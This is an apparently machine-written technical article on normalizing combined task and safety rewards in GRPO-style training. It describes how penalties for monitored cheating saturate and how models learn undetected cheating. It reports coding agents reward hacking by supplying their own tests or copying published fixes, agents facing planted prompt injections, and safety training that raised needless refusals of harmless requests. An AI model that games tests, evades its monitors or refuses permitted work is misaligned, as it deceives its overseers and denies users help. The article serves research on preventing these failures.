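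When most responses violate, the numbers reverse. With seven violators in eight, each violator gets only −0.354 on the safety reward, while the single clean response gets +2.475. The gap is still 2.83, so the model receives a signal, but nearly all of it depends on the one clean response. If that response is also the only one that failed the task, the task reward gives +0.354 to each violator and −2.475 to the clean response, exactly the opposite of the safety reward. With a safety weight of 1 the two rewards cancel, and with any smaller weight training reinforces the violations.

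Advantages computed by subtracting only the mean are also largest for the one response whose reward differs from the rest of its group. But dividing by the standard deviation also gives the most uneven groups more weight than evenly split ones, about 1.5 times as much in groups of eight and four times as much in groups of 64.

### A weight is no longer a price

A designer who subtracts 0.1 for a violation and awards 1 for a correct answer has set a price: ten violations cost as much as one correct answer is worth. Separate normalization does not keep to this price. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, if the normalizing statistics count as fixed, the expected update under GDPO follows an objective in which the raw reward k has the weight

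wₖ / σₖ(x)

where σₖ(x) is that reward's standard deviation on prompt x. The designer's weight therefore grows wherever responses rarely differ on that reward. As the model changes, so do the standard deviations and with them the objective.

On the second prompt above, before the batch step, the violation lowers the advantage by 0.28 and a wrong answer lowers it by 1.87. The ratio is 15% instead of the 10% the designer chose, because violations vary less than correctness in that group.

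With a penalty weight of 1 and raw rewards, a correct answer with a violation earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. With separate normalization at the same weight, the comparison depends on the group. On the second prompt, the one correct answer with a violation gets −1.54 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training discourages the violation much more than a wrong answer. If all four correct answers contain a violation, the two normalized rewards cancel and all eight responses get 0.

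Whether this matters depends on what the reward values mean. If a learned scorer rates harmlessness on an arbitrary scale, there was no particular reason to optimize the raw sum, and a weight on standardized scores is easier to choose. But if the designer set the penalty so that cheating lowers the total reward, separate normalization replaces the intended trade-off with one that depends on how often the model cheats.

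### Rescaling whole groups

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the exchange rate within a group alone. It keeps GRPO's numerator, the total reward minus the group mean, and changes only the denominator. CorrGRPO replaces each variance and covariance there with a correlation, which has no scale, so a reward with a large range can no longer control the denominator. For two rewards with correlation ρ that both vary within the group,

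A = (total reward − group mean) / √(2 + 2ρ)

A reward that is constant within the group contributes nothing to the denominator. If two rewards are identical, ρ is 1 and the denominator is 2, so counting the same success twice does not double the update.

Hu and colleagues prove that this multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by one positive number, so the group's update changes in size but not direction. CorrGRPO can therefore change which prompts count most in a batch, but not the trade-off between task and safety within a group.

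On the first of the two prompts, only the safety reward varies, so the denominator is 1 and the violator's advantage is 0.1 lower than the others'. On the second, the correlation between correctness and safety is −0.38, the denominator is 1.12, and the violator's advantage is 0.09 lower than that of the clean correct answers. CorrGRPO removes almost all of the fifteenfold difference while still weighting a violation a tenth as much as a correct answer. For the same reason, its advantages resemble mean-only advantages, divided by a number between 1.4 and 2 when the two rewards are positively correlated.

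The denominator, √(2 + 2ρ), is zero when the rewards are exact opposites, which can make the advantages very large. In the prompt-injection example with weights of 1 and 0.9, each total differs from the mean by 0.05. The published code adds a millionth under the square root, so the denominator is 0.001 and the advantages are about ±50. Equal weights avoid this because the totals are then all the same.

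Hu and colleagues used equal weights when they tested agents under prompt injection. Their experiment is the most relevant so far on how to normalize a real safety reward. They trained three models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which tool outputs contain planted instructions. The utility and security rewards were each worth 1, so an agent that did nothing earned half the maximum. They tested the models on held-out AgentDojo cases and, without further training, on two other benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent.

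| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed without attack | 10.00% | 21.75% | 26.00% |
| | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed under attack | 6.25% | 9.75% | 13.25% |
| | InjecAgent, successful attacks | 27.12% | 8.80% | 5.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed without attack | 64.75% | 30.00% | 59.75% |
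| | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed under attack | 47.00% | 41.75% | 53.25% |
| | InjecAgent, successful attacks | 36.17% | 13.53% | 6.17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed without attack | 60.00% | 60.00% | 70.00% |
| | Agent Security Bench, tasks completed under attack | 51.50% | 61.50% | 61.75% |
| | InjecAgent, successful attacks | 34.86% | 13.94% | 7.98% |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show why a designer should measure usefulness as well as security. GRPO cut the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks in Agent Security Bench from 64.75% to 30.00%, while CorrGRPO lowered it only to 59.75%. This loss did not appear on AgentDojo, where the GRPO-trained model completed 19 of the 21 attack-free tasks and the CorrGRPO-trained model completed 18. In the 390 AgentDojo cases with an attack, the attacker succeeded once against the GRPO-trained model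 and five times against the CorrGRPO-trained one.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. CorrGRPO uses the same trade-off within each group as GRPO, so the difference must come from how strongly it updates on different groups. Hu and colleagues observed that models trained with CorrGRPO kept more variety in their outputs for longer, especially in AgentDojo, and suggest that this helped the models find better behaviour. Mean-only advantages, which have the same numerator, would be the natural control, but in the agent test they compared CorrGRPO only with GRPO and the untrained models. They also did not run GDPO on this task, so the experiment does not show whether separate normalization would have preserved the 7-billion-parameter model's usefulness.

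In a comparison of all three methods on coding, CorrGRPO had the best average pass rate at every model size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. With CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's final step, the average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. At that stage, changing the denominator only multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number.

### Removing overlap between rewards

Normalizing each reward separately puts them all on the same scale, but two rewards that measure nearly the same thing still have twice the influence of one. Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) is meant to correct both this and the outsized influence of single responses. Bai, Liu and colleagues developed RDPO at the Chinese company Meituan and used it to train the company's LongCat-Flash model (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, 2026).

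The RDPO paper argues that GDPO can let one response take most of a group's advantage when a reward is binary or skewed. If only one response in a group of eight violates the safety rule, its safety advantage always makes up half of the group's total in absolute value, because advantages sum to zero and the other seven must balance it. RDPO instead sorts the responses by score, compresses the gaps between neighbouring scores with a logarithm, and spaces the responses along a scale in proportion to the compressed gaps. It then converts their positions into values from a normal distribution.

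For a yes-or-no safety reward, only one gap is larger than zero, so violators all land at one end of the scale and clean responses at the other, however many there are of each. A lone violator would no longer stand out from the group, which reduces the damage from a false alarm but also removes the extra penalty for a rare real violation. The method also measures gaps against the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the batch. This range is zero when fewer than a quarter of all responses violate, so applying the formula to rare violations would require setting a minimum value for the range.

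The second step, whitening, transforms the rewards so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. RDPO then adds them with equal weights. For two rewards whose normalized values vary equally, whitening only divides their sum by √(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation, and leaves the trade-off between them unchanged. Three of the four task types in Meituan's training mixture had two rewards.

Whitening becomes risky when rewards have unequal weights. Olaleye and colleagues prove that for two rewards with weights a and b, where b is smaller, whitening reverses the second reward if the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). They observed this on mathematics problems with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, where the threshold is 0.55 and the correlation early in training was about 0.98. The share of answers earning the format reward fell from 67% to 13% while accuracy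 kept rising. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.1 for safety, the threshold would be only 0.20, so whitening could train the model to give unsafe answers if correct answers also tended to be safe.

Bai and colleagues first compared the methods on a smaller model. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, RDPO scored 83.6, GDPO 78.6 and GRPO 76.5. The order was reversed on creative writing, where RDPO scored 21.5, GDPO 24.0 and GRPO 26.1, all below the model's score of 30.1 before training. On the larger LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 89.0% on creative writing and GRPO 82.5%, while results on coding were mixed. The LongCat-Flash comparison did not include GDPO, and the rewards covered correctness, instructions, writing quality and length, but not safety.

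### Easy rewards still win

All of these methods concern how strongly each reward affects training, but one reward may also be much easier to earn than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal scaling does not protect the harder one. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with a reward for correctness and an artificial second reward, mostly without success. In the first mathematics test, the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens, and in the other it was for answers that were negative numbers. The figures below give the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

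| Model and second reward | Correctness reward only | Summed GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 48.1% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 63.4% | 22.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 48.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 63.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

With the reward for brevity, both methods produced models that stated a guess in about nine tokens. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every answer was negative. On programming tasks with a reward for fast programs, the models wrote code that ran fast but failed the tests, and MO-GRPO again did about as badly as the summed version.

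A small calculation explains the result for summed rewards. Suppose an easy behaviour always earns the easy reward and also earns the hard one 10% of the time. Another behaviour earns both rewards 10% of the time and the hard reward alone 81% of the time. The second behaviour is correct 91% of the time, but its average total is only 1.01, compared with 1.10 for the first. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update in this model eventually settles on the easy behaviour from any starting point. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO, but their numerical calculations show that it also settles on the easy behaviour if the two rewards seldom occur together, and that otherwise the outcome can depend on where training starts.

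They attribute the failure to how the rewards are combined, but it is at least as much a failure of the objective. On the smaller model, correctness-only training earned an average of 0.31 for correctness and about 0.04 for negative answers. Giving only negative answers earned about 0.02 for correctness and 1.00 for negative answers. With equal weights, the second outcome has the higher total reward, so better normalization can only make training reach it more reliably. A safety reward that a flat refusal always earns could create the same incentive, although none of their second rewards was about safety.

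Under summed normalization, lowering the weight of the second reward only delayed the collapse on the smaller model. On hard problems, where no response was correct, normalization cancelled that weight. GDPO's weights would not cancel in such groups as long as the batch contained other variation, but the only method the study tested that normalizes each reward separately was MO-GRPO, which has no weights.

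Their own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives the second reward only to correct answers. With it, the smaller model solved 45.3% of the problems in the brevity test and the larger one 58.1%, with answers between a third and nearly half shorter than under correctness-only training. To choose which reward to protect, they train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that moves the model least from its starting point. This method selected correctness every time, because the artificial rewards moved the model at least 2.8 times as far.

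However, if a safety reward were conditional on correctness, then with the settings from the paper's experiments, a correct and safe response would earn 1, a correct response that breaks the safety rule would earn 0.5, and every incorrect response would earn 0. A cheat that passes the tests would therefore earn more than an honest failure, even when the monitor catches the cheat.

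## When every response in a group earns the same safety score

When all K responses in a group get the same or nearly the same safety score, the safety reward has undergone variance collapse. This can happen because every response is safe, every response is unsafe, or a learned scorer gives them ratings that differ only by noise.

For a yes-or-no safety reward, let v be the probability that a response to a given prompt breaks the rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses:

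1 − vᴷ − (1 − v)ᴷ

| Violation rate | Mixed groups, K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using a violation rate averaged across prompts can give a misleading result. If a model always breaks the rule on half of its prompts and never on the other half, its average rate is 50%, but none of its groups is mixed.

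### All safe

At a violation rate of 1%, 92.3% of groups of eight are entirely safe, and the safety term has no effect on them. The problem partly corrects itself, because if the rate rises to 5%, a third of the groups contain a violation and the term can affect them. But safety training slows down just when a designer wants to remove the last dangerous responses. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 contains a violation.

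Other parts of the objective still act on these groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which 512 attempts had all succeeded or all failed. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. On a safety prompt, the same penalty would pull a model that had learned to behave safely back towards the less safe reference model.

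### All unsafe

At a violation rate of 90%, 43% of groups of eight responses contain only violations, and at 99% the share is 92.3%. The penalty cancels out in these groups, so the safety feedback weakens as violations become more common.

If the task reward still varies, training can make unsafe behavior worse. Suppose all eight responses to a coding problem cheat and five of them pass the tests. However large the penalty for cheating, the five successful cheats get an advantage of +0.72 and the three failed ones get −1.21, so the model learns to cheat more effectively.

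Chen and colleagues observed this kind of collapse with real safety rewards. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts and found that all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. On difficult prompts the models kept giving unsafe responses, which became more varied as training went on.

They attribute the growing variety to the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping outputs diverse. When the advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. If the bonus has coefficient h, the KL penalty has coefficient β, and every response within reach is unsafe, the best distribution is the reference copy's distribution raised to the power β/(β + h) and rescaled to add up to 1. Because that power is below 1, it flattens the distribution and spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe response. This explanation doesn't apply to runs without an entropy bonus,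 but the safety penalty cancels in those runs too.

### Scores that differ only by noise

A learned safety model rarely gives exactly equal scores. Suppose it rates four equally safe answers 0.970, 0.972, 0.969 and 0.971. Normalizing these scores on their own gives −0.39, +1.16, −1.16 and +0.39, which are as large as the values that real differences in safety would produce.

Summed normalization turns this noise into full-size advantages only when the task reward is also flat. If the first two answers are correct and the last two are wrong, and safety has a weight of 1, the four advantages are +0.864, +0.868, −0.868 and −0.864, so the noise separates the two correct answers by only 0.003. If all four answers are correct, the noise is the only variation left, and the advantages of the same two answers differ by 1.55.

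Separate normalization enlarges the small differences in safety score on both prompts, because the score has the same tiny standard deviation in each. Giving the safety reward a weight of 0.1 limits the damage by shrinking the gap from 1.55 to 0.15 before the batch step. But if the rewards are summed before normalization and every response earns the same task reward, the weight cancels out and has no effect.

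In the household-chore game ALFWorld, Wang tested a random reward with the same variance as the prediction bonus. It cut the success rate to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training. The model could not influence this reward and so could not exploit it, which means the noise alone disrupted learning.

Noise that favours a particular feature does more lasting harm. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate images from text, where a scorer often gives similar images almost identical ratings. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these ratings turns a trivial difference in score into a large training signal, which they call an illusory advantage. In their runs, scores kept rising while images became unnaturally dark under one scorer and oversaturated under another. The images show that a small bias in a scorer can accumulate into an obvious change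 in behaviour, but they alone don't prove that the division caused the change, because models can exploit a flawed scorer without it. As a remedy, *Pref-GRPO* proposes replacing scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons.

### What the small constant does

Most implementations add a small constant ε to s before dividing by it. If all scores are exactly equal, the deviations from the mean are zero, and ε only prevents dividing zero by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* presents ε as the safeguard when rewards are normalized separately and one is nearly constant, but this works only if s is small compared with ε.

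Adding ε to the standard deviation s multiplies each advantage by s/(s + ε). The four noisy ratings above have s = 0.0013. With ε = 0.0001, the advantages keep 93% of their size, and with ε = 0.01 they keep 11%.

A monitoring tool can miss the problem for a similar reason. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of groups whose standard deviation is below about a millionth. This measure would not count the group with the four noisy ratings, even though those ratings contain no information about safety.

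The measure is more useful for yes-or-no rewards. In He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, 28% to 45% of groups had collapsed. Across 245 runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both quantities, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy was caused by collapse.

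### Low variance and slow learning

Low reward variance slows learning even when a scorer ranks every response correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on that time is ten times higher.

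Researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model as the true measure of quality. One training reward ranked all responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it improved true quality more slowly than training on rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where training on a flawed reward stopped improving true quality sooner and could eventually reduce it.

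These runs used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would restore much of the strength of a reward whose differences are small but accurate. That is a good reason to keep the division, but it amplifies scoring errors just as much.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise and concludes that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps only when the real differences are large compared with the noise. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with noisy, continuous scores and made little difference with error-free right-or-wrong rewards. *Part I* similarly reports that, on reasoning problems, removing the division stabilized training on easy data, where nearly all rewards were the same,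 but had little effect where rewards varied more.

### What dynamic sampling discards

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling to replace groups in which every answer earns the same reward. It generates 16 answers to each problem, discards the group if all or none are correct, and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

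DAPO's filter checks only correctness. DAPO also penalizes overlong answers, so a group of correct answers can have different rewards, but the filter discards the group anyway. It would also discard a group whose answers differ only in safety.

If a model answers correctly with probability c, and violations are equally common among right and wrong answers, the filter discards a fraction cᴷ + (1 − c)ᴷ of the groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses, where K is the group size. For groups of eight, this fraction rises from 43% to 92% as the model's accuracy on the task improves from 90% to 99%.

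Cheating makes the filter's selection of groups worse. On an easy coding problem, seven responses may pass honestly and one by cheating. This group would allow a direct comparison between cheating and honest success, but the filter removes it because all eight responses pass. On a hard problem, seven responses may fail honestly while one passes by cheating. The filter keeps this group, where the cheating response earns the highest task reward.

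On the other hand, the filter removes the groups in which summed normalization amplifies noise, since the responses in those groups also earn the same task reward. Filtering on the total reward instead would keep the safety comparisons, but it would also keep the noisy groups, because learned scores almost never tie. A better rule might keep a group if correctness differs or if the safety scores differ by more than the scorer's usual error.

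Any filter of this kind still discards most groups from prompts on which the model almost always misbehaves. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the same objection for hard problems, where a fixed number of samples often includes no successes. It varies the number of samples per prompt instead.

### Larger groups and different prompts

Larger groups help less than the table of mixed groups suggests, because flat groups occur mainly when the model rarely produces the less common kind of response. One group of 64 contains as many violations on average as eight groups of eight. At a violation rate of 1%, nearly every violation in a small group can already be compared with safe responses. With mean-only advantages, subtracting the group mean multiplies the average update by (K − 1)/K, which rises only from 87.5% to 98.4% as the group size K grows from 8 to 64.

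Larger groups reduced the problem in practice but did not eliminate it. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that sampling more responses cut the rate of flat groups, those in which every response earns the same score, by 17%. About 5% of groups were still flat after further measures.

Choosing prompts that provoke violations can raise the violation rate. If the rate rises from 1% to 20%, the share of mixed groups of eight rises from 7.7% to 83%. But the model may become too cautious elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GRPO cut an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's harmful responses on one benchmark from 52% to 19%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. The prompts therefore need to include harmless requests with a reward for helping.

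If a model never behaves safely, a designer needs easier prompts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models on a graph-search problem that the starting model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or finer credit for individual steps all failed. Adding easier examples eventually let the model solve the hard ones without any change to the algorithm. The safety equivalent would be adding prompts on which the model sometimes refuses or reports a problem honestly, though their experiment doesn't test whether that behaviour would carry over to harder prompts.

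Another option is to reuse prompts that recently produced mixed groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) found that this greatly reduced the number of flat groups and sped up early learning, but ordinary training eventually caught up.

### A baseline from outside the group

A fixed baseline lets training discourage every response in a group. If safe responses earn 1, unsafe ones earn 0 and the baseline is 0.5, every response in an all-unsafe group gets an advantage of −0.5. Using a running average of earlier safety scores for the same prompt as the baseline would have a similar effect.

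Averaged over many samples, replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline gains little, because in groups of eight the group mean already gives 87.5% of the same update. When all eight responses are unsafe, a fixed baseline makes them less likely and all other responses more likely, but if 99% of those others are also unsafe, little of the probability goes to safe ones.

AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, strengthens the effect by including made-up rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation of flat groups. With six such rewards in a group of eight, every response gets an advantage of −0.73 if all are wrong and +0.73 if all are correct. On mathematics, AVSPO reduced the share of collapsed groups to between 11% and 18% and improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

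In this formula, a reward of 0 means failure. If a designer gives safe responses 0 and violations −1, each response in a group of eight safe ones would get −0.73, so training would discourage safe behaviour. The method therefore needs a safety reward that gives safe responses a bonus of 1 and violations 0.

General remedies look less promising in safety training. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several methods and averaged its rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks and needless refusals on a fourth. The average was 15.5% after GRPO and slightly worse, between 16.1% and 16.5%, after GDPO and two methods designed for flat groups, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO. GDPO could not have helped when every response in a group was unsafe, because it normalizes each reward separately and a constant reward still becomes zero.

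Their own method, Beacon, reached 1.9%. For each harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, which gives the update a direction even when all sampled responses are unsafe. But Beacon changes several other things, including the rewards for harmless prompts and which responses enter the update. Without the reference answers, it still reached 4.7%, and about half of its responses to harmful prompts during training were safe with or without them. The imitation step therefore helped, but it explains only a small part of the improvement over GRPO.

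### Limiting the influence of doubtful scores

A floor on the denominator limits how much noise is amplified. If the safety score's standard deviation is set to at least 0.1, none of the four noisy ratings gets an advantage with a magnitude above 0.015. A lone violator on a scale from 0 to 1 still gets −2.475, because its group's standard deviation is 0.354, which is above the floor. Adding 0.1 to every denominator instead would weaken the violator's advantage to −1.93.

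Under summed normalization, the floor also affects real violations with small penalties. If one response in a group of eight incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the rewards are otherwise equal, the standard deviation is 0.035 and the floor reduces the violator's advantage from −2.475 to −0.875. This may be desirable, because dividing by such a small standard deviation gives the penalty far more weight than the designer intended.

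Dropping the division altogether also works. *Learning When to Think* (2026) did this because a slight discount for longer reasoning would otherwise have produced full-size advantages whenever all answers were correct.

If a scorer's error rates are known, a designer can try to correct for them. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad responses that the scorer passes and ρ⁻ the share of good ones that it fails. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward r with

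(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

which equals the true reward on average. Because this only shifts and rescales the rewards, GRPO's division cancels it. They therefore also replace the denominator with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, subject to a minimum.

This correction increases the penalty for a lone false alarm when it should reduce it. Suppose both error rates are 10% and a monitor flags one response in a group of eight. Subtracting the variance due to errors shrinks the denominator, so the flagged response's advantage goes from −2.475 to −4.68, provided the minimum doesn't apply. Yet 38% of groups in which every response is honest would contain exactly one false alarm. The correction restores the signal's average strength but can't identify which flags are wrong.

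The reported gains are also hard to interpret. On school mathematics with one imperfect reward model, the full correction raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. Correcting only the rewards gave 72.8%, although dividing by the group's standard deviation should cancel that correction and leave accuracy unchanged. Chance differences between runs may therefore be larger than the gain. If advantages are computed by subtracting only the group mean, and error rates are the same for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant. When a safety reward is one term in a sum, this is equivalent to raising its weight.

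*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second score to judge how far to trust the training score. In their test on medical questions, a response keeps its full weight if the training score exceeds the second score by no more than 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at a gap of 0.2 and to 0.07 at a gap of 0.3.

STAR-GRPO applies these weights before it computes the group's baseline. If one response in eight has an undeservedly high score, ordinary GRPO gives each of the others an advantage of −0.35, and shrinking the outlier's advantage afterwards doesn't change theirs. With a weight of 0.05 for the outlier, STAR-GRPO limits the outlier's advantage to 0.05 and the others' to less than 0.01 in size. It also multiplies each group's advantages by the group's average weight, so groups with doubtful scores produce small updates. It normalizes advantages with one scale for the whole batch,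 and this scale has a lower bound, so tiny differences in score stay small.

In the medical test, an independent judge's average rating rose from 0.271 with GRPO to 0.317 with STAR-GRPO, while the training score fell slightly. The training scorer credited some criteria that the judge did not, and the share of such criteria fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. The rewards measured the quality of medical answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about penalties for unsafe conduct.

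Tian and colleagues prove that comparing two scores cannot reveal an error that shifts both equally. Their weighting also reduces a response's influence only when the training score is too high. A false alarm makes the score too low, so the wrongly flagged response would keep its full weight unless a designer changed the rule to penalize gaps in both directions.

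## Why a larger penalty for cheating may not deter it

Reward hacking, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem, occurs in ordinary training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead found a published fix and based their patch on it. Such a patch can pass the tests even though the agent never worked out the repair.

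A large enough penalty makes cheating earn less on average than failing honestly, even if the monitor misses some cheats. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the monitor catches a fraction q of all cheats and subtracts P from the reward of each one it catches. A cheat that always passes then earns 1 − qP on average, which is below 0 when P exceeds 1/q. If the monitor catches one cheat in four, P must exceed 4 for cheating to earn less than an honest failure. But GRPO trains on advantages, and dividing by the group's standard deviation limits how negative an advantage can become.

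### Saturation

Write eᵢ for the penalized response's deviation from the group mean. All deviations sum to zero, so eᵢ is minus the sum of the other K − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of K − 1 numbers is at most K − 1 times the sum of their squares. The squares of all K deviations add up to (K − 1)s², so

eᵢ² ≤ (K − 1) · ( (K − 1)s² − eᵢ² )

Collecting the terms in eᵢ² gives K · eᵢ² ≤ (K − 1)²s², and therefore

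|Aᵢ| = |eᵢ| / s ≤ (K − 1) / √K

The magnitude of a response's advantage cannot exceed 2.475 in a group of eight or 3.75 in a group of 16, however large the penalty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit and shows that a lone penalized response approaches it as the penalty grows. In a group of K responses, the differences among the other K − 1 rewards become negligible next to the penalty, so those responses all approach the same advantage, +1/√K, including wrong answers and any cheats that the monitor missed.

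Suppose four of eight responses pass and four fail, and a monitor catches one of the passing responses cheating.

| Penalty | Caught response | Three other passes | Four failures | Gap between pass and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.14 | −0.88 | 2.02 |
| 1 | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 | 1.93 |
| 2 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −2.29 | +0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
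| 10 | −2.45 | +0.52 | +0.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 | −2.47 | +0.37 | +0.34 | 0.03 |

With a penalty of 1, the caught response gets the same advantage as a wrong answer. Doubling the penalty lowers the caught response's advantage substantially, but raising it from 4 to 100 lowers that advantage by only 0.18. That increase also nearly eliminates the gap in advantage between passing and failing responses, and training starts to reinforce wrong answers. If one of the three other passing responses is an undetected cheat, that cheat still gets an advantage of +0.52 at a penalty of 10.

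Models penalized for detected cheating can still learn to cheat in undetected ways. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO in settings where a classifier could flag only some cheating. When they penalized the flagged responses, the models ended up with a high rate of undetected cheating. This can happen without saturation, because a penalty on flagged responses leaves the reward for all other cheats in place.

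Advantages that only subtract the group mean have no such limit. With a penalty of 10, the caught response in the example gets −8.25, the other passing responses get +1.75 and the failing ones get +0.75, so the gap between passing and failing stays at 1. But training code often clips the gradient, which shrinks the whole update when it is too large, so one extreme advantage can still weaken what the model learns from the rest of the batch.

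### Below the reward for honest failure

Whether a penalty deters cheating depends mostly on whether a caught cheat gets a lower reward than an honest failure. If a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing, a natural choice is to give a caught cheat b, because it is really a failure. Suppose three of eight responses pass by cheating and the other five fail honestly. Without a penalty, the cheats each get an advantage of +1.21 and the failures each get −0.72. If the monitor catches all three cheats and each gets b, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training no longer reinforces the cheats but doesn't discourage them.

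The reflected penalty gives a caught cheat a reward of 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward b as the pass reward a is above it. With a = 1 and b = 0, that is −1. Every reward r in this group then becomes 2b − r, which flips the sign of each reward's deviation from the group mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The cheats therefore get an advantage of −1.21 and the failures get +0.72.

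When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, giving the cheats any reward below b has the same effect in this group, because only two reward values remain and the distance between them cancels. The size of the reward does matter for mean-only advantages, where −0.1 would push against the cheats only a tenth as hard as −1. A reward between b and a leaves the cheats with positive advantages in both versions.

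The failure reward does discourage cheating when a group also contains an honest success. In a group with two correct answers, two caught cheats and four honest failures, it gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.62 and the other six responses −0.54. It therefore discourages cheating only as much as honest failure. With the reflected penalty, the correct answers get +1.32, the cheats −1.32 and the honest failures 0.

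The reflected penalty, like any other, cancels out when all eight responses in a group receive it. It also reinforces honest failures when a group has no honest success. This discourages cheating, as intended, but doesn't teach the model how to do the task.

### Which responses to check

By the earlier calculation, the reflected penalty makes cheating worse than failing only if the monitor catches more than half of all cheats. Li and colleagues studied a harder case, in which training relies on a check that uses few resources but that the model can game, and a reliable check uses too many resources to run on every response.

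The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. A loophole in the basic check let a response supply its own tests. At each step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 16 problems. A response earned 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for a program that compiled but failed, so under the reflected penalty a response caught cheating earned −2.5. The model already cheated in 24.2% of its responses when training began, and training ran for 40 steps.

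In one set of runs, the reliable check covered the passing responses in eight groups per step. Late cheating is the share of responses that cheated in the last ten steps.

| Passing responses checked | Reward for a caught cheat | Late cheating | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none caught | 53.40% | 0 |
| Eight random groups | Failure reward | 42.46% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Failure reward | 46.37% | 3,348 |
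| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Reflected penalty | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All groups | Failure reward | 3.12% | 5,161 |

With the choice of groups held fixed, changing the reward for a caught cheat almost eliminated cheating. Each row is a single run, but the researchers repeated the comparison over three seeds (runs with different random starting conditions), checking every passing response. When a caught cheat earned as much as an honest failure, late cheating was 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36%, so catching every cheat was not reliably enough to prevent cheating. With the reflected penalty, late cheating was zero in all three runs.

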